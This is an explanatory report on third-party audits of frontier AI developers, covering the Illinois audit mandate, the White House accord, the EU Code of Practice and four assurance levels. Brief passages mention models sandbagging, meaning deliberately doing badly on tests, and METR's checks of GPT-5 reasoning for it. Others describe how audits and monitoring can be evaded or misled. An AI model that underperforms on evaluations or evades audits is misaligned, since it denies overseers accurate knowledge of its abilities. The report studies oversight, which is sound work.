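# Third-Party Auditing of Frontier AI Models and Its Readiness for Mandatory Annual Audits

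## What a frontier AI audit is, and the argument that auditors are not ready

In a frontier AI audit, a qualified outsider examines a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The auditor then judges whether the company's claims are true or whether it meets a set of requirements. Financial auditors do much the same for company accounts. The practice is new for AI, and no American state required it until 2026.

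On July 6, 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. No other state imposes this duty, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden. The White House has obtained a voluntary pledge from six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The pledge sets no date by which the auditors must finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

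NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, says that nobody can perform the audits Illinois wants. In May, its vice president for government affairs, Amy Bos, told an Illinois House committee that developers would face fines of up to $3 million unless they could find "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits" under standards that nobody has written (Bos, 2026, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Whether she is right depends a good deal on what "audit" means, and people use the word loosely.

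### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper with contributors from more than two dozen organisations, gives the most careful definitions. An invented developer, Larkfield, can illustrate them. Larkfield is about to release a new model and has published a frontier AI framework, the protocols by which it promises to assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Under one rule in the framework, staff must ask the model 400 questions about making biological weapons before each release. If it answers more than half correctly, Larkfield must delay the release until it has added safeguards and its chief risk officer has signed off.

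When staff run the questions and find that the model gets 31 percent right, they have done an evaluation, which is any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation behind it. An evaluation can start without a claim to check, and it need not end in a verdict. Verification starts from a claim. Larkfield's release notes give the 31 percent figure, so someone reads the logs, reruns a sample of the questions, and confirms that the figure is right and that staff tested the version the public received. Assessment covers either activity or both, at any level of rigour, so a blogger who spends an evening trying to get weapons advice out of the model has made an assessment.

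An audit is much narrower. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. The blogger has no audit criteria, which are the stated requirements that findings are judged against, and produces no conclusion that a regulator or customer could rely on. An audit's assurance level is how much confidence its conclusion deserves, given the access, time and methods behind it.

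Brundage and colleagues define *frontier AI* auditing even more strictly, requiring a third-party auditor with deep, secure access to non-public information. By that definition, they wrote, frontier AI auditing "does not yet exist". Yet the same part of their paper counts a review by the nonprofit evaluator METR of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels. So "does not yet exist" can mean that nobody has done any such audit, or only that nobody has done a complete one, and the two readings lead to rather different policies.

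Auditors in other industries also sort checks by who performs them. When Larkfield's own staff run the 400 questions, that is a first-party check, even if a separate internal team repeats the work. A hospital chain that tests the model before buying it performs a second-party check, because it is outside Larkfield but has a stake in the deal. A third-party check comes from someone independent of both Larkfield and the buyer. Real cases can be hard to classify. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's systems, and a direct competitor is outside the company but has an interest in the result.

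Not every third-party check is an audit. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three jobs that outsiders do. In "confirmation", outsiders would examine Larkfield's own tests, for instance by asking whether the 400 questions measure the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of textbook microbiology. In "robustness", they would use their own methods to try to break the safeguards. In "supplementation", Larkfield, which has no virologist, would hire one to help write the questions. The virologist would not be checking anyone's claims, but Larkfield could truthfully report the work in a release note as third-party involvement.

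### The model, the company or the rulebook

An auditor could examine Larkfield's model, Larkfield as a company, or Larkfield's obedience to its own rules. The answers can come apart.

A model audit tests what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. If the auditor's own results match the 31 percent and the safeguards survive two weeks of attacks, the model passes. Those tests would not reveal that Larkfield's engineers have been using a stronger, unreleased model for months, or that a contractor can copy the model's weights (its numerical parameters) onto a laptop. A company audit would look for such problems. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing whole companies because risk comes from software, hardware and governance together, and because a model can do harm without being released to the public. They call the mistake of judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error".

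In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether Larkfield did what its framework says. If the logs show that staff ran the 400 questions the day after the release, Larkfield fails its compliance audit even though its model passed the model audit. The reverse can happen if Larkfield raises its threshold from 50 percent to 90, publishes the change, and follows the new rule exactly. If its next model scores 85 percent, the company can release it with no extra safeguards and still get a clean report on that rule.

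Whether a threshold of 90 percent makes sense is a question of adequacy. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, and both from audits of AI systems. They prefer "review" to "audit" for compliance checks because "review" usually refers to rules that an organisation has adopted voluntarily, while a compliance "audit" typically concerns legal duties and tends to be more formal. On that usage, an outsider who checks Larkfield against its rulebook performs a review if Larkfield chose to have the check, and an audit if a statute requires it.

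The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a compliance audit. The auditor examines whether the developer meets the Act's requirements on frameworks, which include following the framework the developer wrote. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, which are its procedures for making sure that its people follow the rules. The auditor does not judge the model, and the law firm Akerman observed that the Act does not on its face empower Illinois to say which models are good or bad.

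Several kinds of organisation already do parts of this work:

- Specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models for dangerous abilities and tendencies.
- Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release.
- Accounting firms, above all the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), examine whether organisations follow stated procedures and put their name to the result.
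- Certification and security firms, such as Schellman and NCC Group, check companies' security and management practices, often against published standards.

None of these covers the whole job. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a Big Four firm with an evaluation firm for a more ambitious review. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, but neither background alone qualifies anyone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in how the market develops.

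### The argument from immaturity

Critics of a mandate make several claims that are easy to run together. Set out as premises and a conclusion, with their sources, the argument goes like this:

1. *There are no accepted standards.* The Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Bos answers that no standards organisation, regulator or industry group has developed such standards for frontier model safety, and that the audits have no defined methodology either. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a report from September 2026, likewise found no standard for a rigorous audit.

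2. *There are no accredited auditors.* Accreditation is formal recognition by a higher body that an auditor is competent and impartial. Bos says that the field has no broadly recognised certification standards, no licensing and no established oversight, though according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an advocacy group's survey, California and Virginia have since enacted first steps towards registering or licensing auditors.

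3. *There are too few auditors.* Bos puts this in its most extreme form, that the auditors are "non-existent". Milder versions come from elsewhere. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that few organisations could conduct rigorous and secure outside assessments. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team.

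4. *Audits would delay releases.* This premise does not come from NetChoice's testimony, which speaks of chilled investment and innovation. It can draw on Homewood and colleagues, who warn that reviews take up the time of staff and senior managers, and who consider holding back some development or deployment steps until a company complies. In its strongest version it assumes a release gate, a rule that a model may not go out until a required check is complete.

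5. *Audits would hurt smaller firms most.* Bos argues that large incumbents can absorb compliance burdens more easily than startups can. Homewood and colleagues give a mechanism: some of the costs of a review do not vary with its scope, so a small company pays them out of a much smaller budget.

6. *Therefore, no mandate yet.* Bos asked legislators to reject the bill or at least to take the audit out of it. Her fallback was an independent study of whether the standards, infrastructure and evaluators exist or could realistically come into being, with any audit duty starting only after the study is complete and the foundations are in place.

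The claims about standards, accreditation and the number of auditors are meant to show that compliance is impossible. The claims about delay and small firms are meant to show that it would be harmful, and they rest partly on the shortage of auditors, since a shortage would lead to queues and high fees. A reader could accept either half of the argument without the other. For example, someone might think that Larkfield could find a competent auditor tomorrow, but that the fee would still ruin a younger rival.

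Even if every premise is true, the conclusion follows only if auditors will still lack what they need when the duty begins, or if a law should never impose a duty before the means of meeting it exist. Much of the disagreement is about this extra assumption. Bos comes close to stating it when she allows that competent auditors "could eventually emerge" but objects that the bill creates no pathway or timeline for developing what they would need.

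She separately criticised the bill's vague wording, arguing that no auditor can test compliance with an undefined term. Two of the items she criticised, a ban on deploying models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and a category of "child safety risk", do not appear in the operative sections of the Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed. Another phrase she criticised, "no meaningful human oversight", remains in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk.

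### The reply, and what "mature enough" means

*Show Your Work* (2026), a comment that NYU's Stern School of Business published ten days after the signing, called the industry's argument weak. It also described an unusual split in which Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have to undergo the audits, endorsed the bill, while two other technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, joined NetChoice in opposing it.

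NYU Stern argues that the 2028 start date gives developers, regulators and auditors enough time to prepare, and that the law itself will encourage the development of expertise, standards and methods. This directly addresses the unstated step in the critics' argument. The reply also points to the limited scope of the audit. Illinois requires auditors to check only whether a developer followed its own published framework. They can do that without settling how to measure a model's dangerous capabilities or whether its safeguards suffice, questions on which experts still disagree. The comment does not address delayed releases or smaller firms.

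NYU Stern attached conditions for both auditors and developers. Auditors need better methods and clearer terms of engagement, and the state's emergency management agency could help by issuing non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Developers must publish commitments concrete enough to check. Some current frameworks say only that the company "may" seek outside expert input. If Larkfield's framework said this, an auditor could not find the company in breach of it.

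One can also accept most of the critics' description and still support the law. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), who founded a company that sells AI assurance, wrote that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist" but denied that this was a flaw in it. They compared the moment to the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electrical products were causing fires and nobody independent was testing them.

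Auditors' maturity is more useful to judge against a particular mandate, though the two sides often discuss the profession as simply ready or unready. Auditors are *mature enough* for a mandate if, by the date it takes effect, they can supply what it requires: criteria clear enough that competent auditors would reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and enough people with the necessary competence and independence.

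The last condition is simple arithmetic. Suppose a mandate covers *N* developers and requires *f* audits a year of each, and that qualified auditors can complete *K* audits a year at the depth the mandate demands. This *K* is the audit capacity, and the condition is

*N* × *f* ≤ *K*.

*K* shrinks as audits get deeper, because each one takes more people and time. In a hypothetical case, eight developers each need one audit a year, and the existing auditors can complete either twelve compliance audits or three thorough examinations of a whole company. They have more than enough capacity if the law requires compliance audits, but if it requires thorough examinations, five developers go unaudited.

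On Brundage and colleagues' account, whether auditors are ready also depends on the depth of the audit. They recommend the lowest of their assurance levels as a starting point for frontier AI generally, and judge the top two not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

A mandate can also be easy to meet because it requires very little. The White House accord calls for outside assessment but, as Desai complained, doesn't specify who is qualified to do it or what counts as independent. Auditors are ready to meet so loose a requirement almost by default, and two companies could both fulfil the pledge even if one's assessment was much less rigorous than the other's.

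## What the laws and pledges require of auditors

Illinois requires much more than the White House accord does, and nearly all of its requirements are in Section 10(d) of the Act. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, 2026. The House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27 without amendments, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The bill still included the audit requirement, which Bos had asked to have removed.

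### Who must hire an auditor, and when

The Illinois General Assembly's text requires a company to hire an auditor if it meets two tests. It must have trained, or started to train, a frontier model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates include parent, subsidiary and sister companies, so a small laboratory that meets the computing test has to hire an auditor if its group's revenue is above the threshold. The revenue test exempts an independent startup with $400 million in revenue, however capable its model.

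The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but many of its main duties start a year later (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Suppose Larkfield's revenue passes $500 million during 2028. It becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, and must have a published framework that day, because that duty has no grace period. Its audit duty starts 90 days later, on April 1.

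For companies already over the threshold, the Illinois framework and audit duties both begin on January 1, 2028, so an auditor hired that day would find no record of compliance with the framework rules. This matters less because California has required the same class of company to publish and follow a framework since January 2026, and most developers will have two years of practice to show.

The Act also does not specify the period an audit must cover or the date by which the auditor must report. It requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor, so Larkfield's larger rivals could perhaps hire one in November 2028 and receive the report in early 2029, more than two and a half years after the governor signed the law. The Attorney General might object that a yearly audit has to be finished within the year, and the text does not settle the point. If the audit can be finished after the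 year ends, auditors have more time to prepare than the 2028 date suggests.

From January 1, 2027, large frontier developers in Illinois must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which must publish a list of those that have filed. The number of developers on the list is *N* in the capacity condition, so the state will know how many audits to expect a year before the first ones are due.

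### Who may be the auditor

The Act sets a competence test for auditors, but nobody applies it in advance. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This experience requirement concerns past work, so an accounting firm that once hired two model evaluators as contractors for another client could cite that experience. The Act does not expressly require the firm to assign such people to the Illinois audit, though the firm would still have to show that it was competent overall.

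The developer chooses the auditor. The statute names no accrediting body, creates no licence or register, and does not direct the emergency management agency to approve auditors or write standards for them. If Larkfield hired an unqualified firm, the Attorney General could later sue on the ground that Larkfield had not obtained the audit that Section 10(d) requires, and a court would have to decide what competence means. So the lack of accredited auditors, one of the premises in the critics' argument, does not by itself make compliance impossible in Illinois, but it does mean a developer cannot be sure beforehand that its choice will satisfy the law.

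Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase from financial auditing whose meaning for AI is unsettled.

Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, but the Act does not define "financial interest". The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The Act has no rule on how many years a developer may keep the same auditor, or on whether the auditor may sell it other services.

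### What the auditor sees and writes

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. The developer may impose security rules, such as making the auditor read documents on its premises, restricting notes and copies, and requiring confidentiality.

Those restrictions could make the work awkward, because auditors normally keep working papers so that someone else can check how they reached a conclusion. Larkfield could cite its trade secrets to restrict note-taking, but the auditor would still have to describe the methods and evidence in the report. The guarantee of access also refers only to "materials", so an auditor who wanted to run tests on a model or question engineers would have to argue that the right extends that far.

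The report must contain seven things:

1. whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
2. any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for complying better;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has appointed senior people to be responsible and given them real power;
4. a list of the people who worked on the audit;
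5. the auditor's procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
6. the method of the audit and the kind of information behind it;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material", which leaves a lot to the auditor's judgement. If Larkfield released five models in a year and ran its 400 questions a day late on one of them, one auditor might call that a material deviation and another might leave it out as trivial. Both might still report substantial compliance. Guidance from the state or a professional body could narrow this gap in the audit criteria. The assessment of internal controls leaves even more to judgement, because it has no pass mark.

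### What the auditor judges

The auditor measures the developer against "the requirements of this Section", which means Section 10 and no other part of the Act. Section 10 covers the following:

- the framework, and whether the developer follows it;
- the transparency reports that accompany new models;
- regular summaries to the state of the risks from models that the developer uses internally;
- the truth of the developer's statements about catastrophic risk.

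Section 15 requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and Section 20 protects whistleblowers. A developer could violate both sections and still receive a clean audit, unless its framework included the same commitments.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and risks from internal use. The audit therefore covers more than a test of one released model. If Larkfield's engineers had been using a stronger, unreleased model for months, the auditor would have to ask whether they had followed the framework's rules on internal use.

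But Illinois does not set the thresholds, so Larkfield could still raise its own. It would have 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification for the change. The auditor would check that the justification was published, not whether it was good.

One clause of Section 10 can require an auditor to judge a model as well as check compliance with rules. Section 10(f) forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and an auditor who reports on compliance with all of Section 10 has to consider it. If Larkfield's website claimed that its model could not help anyone make a biological weapon, an auditor could not test the claim by reading the minutes of meetings. Someone with technical knowledge would have to examine the test results, and perhaps the quality of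 the tests. NYU Stern's reply, that auditors need only check whether a developer followed its own framework, therefore slightly understates the difficulty of the job. An auditor could keep the task manageable by looking only for public statements that contradict the company's internal records.

The Illinois Act does not require developers to complete an audit or prove that a model is safe before releasing it, although PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) described it as requiring such proof. By the time a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

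Only the developer's own framework can require approval before a release, as Larkfield's does by making the chief risk officer sign off on a high-scoring model. The auditor would check, possibly many months later, that the officer signed in time. The critics' warning about delayed releases therefore has little support in the text of the Illinois audit clause, however much staff time an audit may take.

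### Publication and penalties

Once the report arrives, the developer has 30 days to make public a redacted copy and a short summary. It must also send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It may remove trade secrets, details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything that other laws require it to withhold. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information.

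Officials who ask for the report are entitled only to a redacted version. A separate clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain them sometimes. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million, the figure Bos cited, for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is negligible. Only the Attorney General can bring the case.

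A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the Act and faces the same maximum penalties. A critical audit report is not itself a violation, but it may become the state's best evidence against the developer that paid for it. The Act has no penalty for careless or dishonest auditors, although general laws on fraud and negligence could still apply.

### How a federal regime could replace the Illinois audit

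Governor Pritzker said at the signing that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", as Capitol News Illinois reported. Section 17 of the Act prepares for that possibility. It tells the emergency management agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that a developer may follow instead of the Illinois rules. To qualify, a federal document must:

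- set standards for reporting serious incidents that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, though the reports need not go to Illinois;
- aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act's;
- require large developers to undergo independent third-party audits, on terms substantially equivalent or stricter.

A developer that prefers the federal route declares this to the agency. Illinois then treats it as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and any failure to meet that standard counts as a violation of the Illinois Act. Congress could not easily use this section to free developers from audits, since a federal regime without them would not qualify. (Congress could still override state law directly, which is a different matter.)

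The federal audits that Section 17 describes would also differ slightly in scope from the Illinois audit. They would cover a developer's incident reporting, which the Illinois audit does not, and its assessment of catastrophic risks. Auditing that assessment could come closer to addressing whether a model is dangerous. The agency will have to decide how much difference "substantially equivalent" permits.

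For now it has little to designate. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (September 30, 2026) reports that Congress was at an impasse and President Trump still opposed federal legislation.

### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 is the administration's substitute for such a law. Its six signatories promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. The four-point plan also calls for oversight staff with enough authority, outside assessment, and a board committee to review progress. According to Duball, the administration announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", which is close to NetChoice's view of auditors.

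The accord set no deadlines, as Stan points out. The White House set some on December 3, after officials met with the companies. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team, and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

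On this timetable, the auditors arrive a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. They might help write those standards, which would be useful to the companies but leave the auditors judging their own work later.

It is also unclear what the auditors would do. Under the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". If "to monitor model safety" applies to the auditor, the job is continuing observation, which need not be an audit. Stan's summary assigns the monitoring only to the internal team and does not specify the auditor's task.

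The December deadline will be an early but weak test of Bos's claim that the auditors do not exist. If all six companies sign contracts by December 31, that will show that auditing firms are willing to take the work, but not that they are competent, because the accord sets no qualifications for them.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union took a different approach, built around testing models. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", regardless of the developer's revenue. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

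A developer that signs the chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate, rather than audit, such a model, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk they are evaluating, technical skill and experience in testing models, and secure ways of handling information. The Code also provides for outside reviews of security. A signatory gives the available reports from the outside evaluators and security reviewers to the European Commission's AI Office, as part of a larger report on the model.

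A signatory may skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when it looked early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why no outside evaluator took part.

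The second exception directly answers the argument from immaturity, because the drafters foresaw a shortage of evaluators and specified what a developer should do about it. Illinois has no equivalent. If Larkfield advertised for an auditor and no competent firm applied, it would be in breach, and could only hope that the Attorney General declined to sue or that a court set a low penalty. The obvious weakness of the European approach is that a developer offering a low fee, little access and a tight schedule might attract no suitable evaluator and so qualify for the exception.

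The Code comes closest of these regimes to making outside evaluation a condition of release, because the evaluation is part of a risk assessment that the developer must complete before putting the model on the European market. A developer that cannot find an evaluator may release the model without an outside evaluation.

### States that require disclosure only

Capitol News Illinois describes the Illinois law as modelled on similar bills in California and New York, but neither state requires an audit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, both require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Under SB 53, the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and the developer's transparency reports must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer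 can satisfy the reporting rule by disclosing that no outside evaluators were involved. Illinois copied both provisions and added an audit requirement.

| Regime | Who falls under it | Qualifications of the outsider | Frequency | Release gate | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with group revenue over $500 million | Demonstrated competence and no financial interest; no accreditation needed | Yearly from 2028 | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
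| White House accord | Six signatories | None specified | Hire by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing | None | None announced |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 operations | Expertise in the risk, skill in testing models, information security | Per model, with two exceptions | Partial | Under the AI Act, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
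| California SB 53 and New York RAISE | Large frontier developers | No audit required | No audit required | None | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million, then $3 million, in New York |

### The audit clauses that failed

Earlier bills in both states included audit requirements. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His stated reason was mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them, not that it required audits. A draft of SB 53, SB 1047's successor, included yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before passing the bill in 2025. New York's RAISE bill also started with a yearly audit, but the version that became law does not include it.

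The Illinois clause closely resembles the one in SB 1047, including the assessment of internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. But it omits two SB 1047 provisions that would have helped with the problems described above: a ban on auditors knowingly misrepresenting material facts in their reports, and an instruction to a state agency to write binding requirements for the audits. The second provision would have greatly weakened Bos's objection that Illinois created no pathway towards proper standards.

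## How deep audits go today and how long their findings last

Illinois requires an auditor to reach conclusions but sets no minimum for the evidence behind them. One auditor could spend two weeks reading documents and another could spend six months inside Larkfield, and both could report that it had substantially complied. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers could tell such reports apart. A higher level means the auditor stayed longer, saw more and took less on trust. A company audited at a higher level hasn't necessarily done better, because an auditor can be highly confident that its safeguards are terrible.

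### The four assurance levels

The levels differ partly in how much of a model the auditor can see. With *black-box* access, an auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, much as a customer would. With *white-box* access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, and can modify the model, for instance by training it further. *Gray-box* access is a loosely defined range between the two. For example, an auditor might study some of the internals and switch off every safeguard without having a copy of the weights.

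| Level | Duration | Access to the model | Access to the company | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, but with several versions, visible reasoning and filters that the auditor can turn off | Written statements, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff | Achievable already |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Gray-box, for several key systems | Decision records, past incidents, records of computing use, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
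| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box, for all models | Any system, process or decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Weights, training data and tamper-evident logs | Full access for several independent teams, with inspections at short notice | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities on Larkfield's new model, makes some attempts to break its safeguards, and reads the documents Larkfield supplies. The auditor would typically conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor would probably notice an ability that shows up in standard tests, or a glaring mismatch between Larkfield's policy and its paperwork. But an AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, and so would miss an undisclosed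 training run, an ability that emerges only with expert prompting, or a written procedure that staff ignore. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call such a limited review an audit.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered first-hand. The auditor reruns a sample of Larkfield's tests to check that staff ran them as described, and looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The auditor also compares release checklists and escalation logs with what staff say in interviews about how the company makes decisions, and checks that the audited model is the one the public receives. The auditor might then report having reproduced Larkfield's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release gate for this model. Such an audit can expose negligence, cherry-picked results and written rules that the company doesn't follow,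 but not problems in systems outside the sample. It would probably also miss a sophisticated fraud, because the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively lying.

At AAL-3, auditors drop most of that assumption and stay long term, with the authority to examine anything. They review major training runs and releases as they happen, while automated monitoring tracks changes in the models. A certificate stops being valid after a material change. With good records of computing use, auditors could state that Larkfield had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. They would catch most concealment, but not a scheme that tampered with the monitoring equipment or involved several parties acting together.

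AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. Auditors would check hardware as well as software, sometimes by destroying sample chips to look for tampering, and would pay bounties to whistleblowers who revealed hidden computing. They could then confirm that a company had kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. Only an entirely new method of evasion, or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography, should defeat them. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. The forecast dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

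### How an accurate audit can mislead

Higher levels also widen what the auditor looks at, which reduces the risk of an abstraction error, or judging a whole company from one part of it. A recent case shows how easily such an error could happen. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in a risk report in August.

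If an outsider had tested the public version of Claude during those months and found that the filters worked, the finding would have been correct. But it would have been wrong to conclude from it that Anthropic ran its most capable models behind working filters. Brundage and colleagues call this variety "portfolio blindness", because a developer runs many versions of its models and an auditor tends to see the most visible or best-behaved one. Another variety, "configuration drift", arises over time. If an auditor tests a model with one set of filters and tools and the company changes a setting the next week, the report no longer describes the system in use.

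### Where the Illinois audit fits on the scale

The Illinois audit requires different amounts of work from the auditor in examining the company and the model, so it doesn't fit neatly into any one level.

On the company side, AAL-1 isn't enough. The central question in a compliance audit is whether staff followed the framework, and Brundage and colleagues list gaps between documents and practice among the things an AAL-1 audit can't detect. An AAL-1 audit also covers one system, whereas the Illinois auditor must consider all of Larkfield's frontier models, including those it uses only internally. A reliable Illinois audit would therefore need the decision records, logs and interviews of AAL-2.

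On the model side, it needs much less. An auditor needs dated logs, and perhaps a rerun of a few dozen questions, to find out whether Larkfield asked its 400 questions before each release. Gray-box access and months of attacks on the safeguards would add little. The main exception is the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which can require the auditor to examine technical questions.

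However, the Act does not require AAL-2 evidence. An auditor could accept signed statements from Larkfield's managers, interview nobody, and report substantial compliance. The auditor would have to describe the method, so a careful reader could tell that the conclusion rested on little evidence. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its assurance level, and Illinois could recommend this in guidance without changing the law.

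Whether critics are right that nobody can perform the required audits therefore depends on how much evidence Illinois will expect. Plenty of firms could collect signed statements. It is less clear whether anyone can do the company half of AAL-2 at a frontier developer, but past outside reviews provide some evidence.

### What outside reviewers have done so far

In many of these reviews, outside reviewers depended heavily on information that the developer chose to supply. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to search the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR had no obvious way to check those answers.

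A year later the method was similar. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before deployment, with ten business days of access through an interface that showed the model's reasoning. It ran a few of its own tests but relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the result. This is AAL-1 work, and two weeks is at the short end for that level.

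METR's review for gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download, covered OpenAI's experimental methods. *Updates*, METR's running list of its work, records that METR recommended changes to the experiments OpenAI was using to judge the models' dangers, and later published the recommendations with OpenAI's follow-up. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this was confirmation. The review could improve the experiments, but it was not an independent measurement of the models or a check on the company as a whole.

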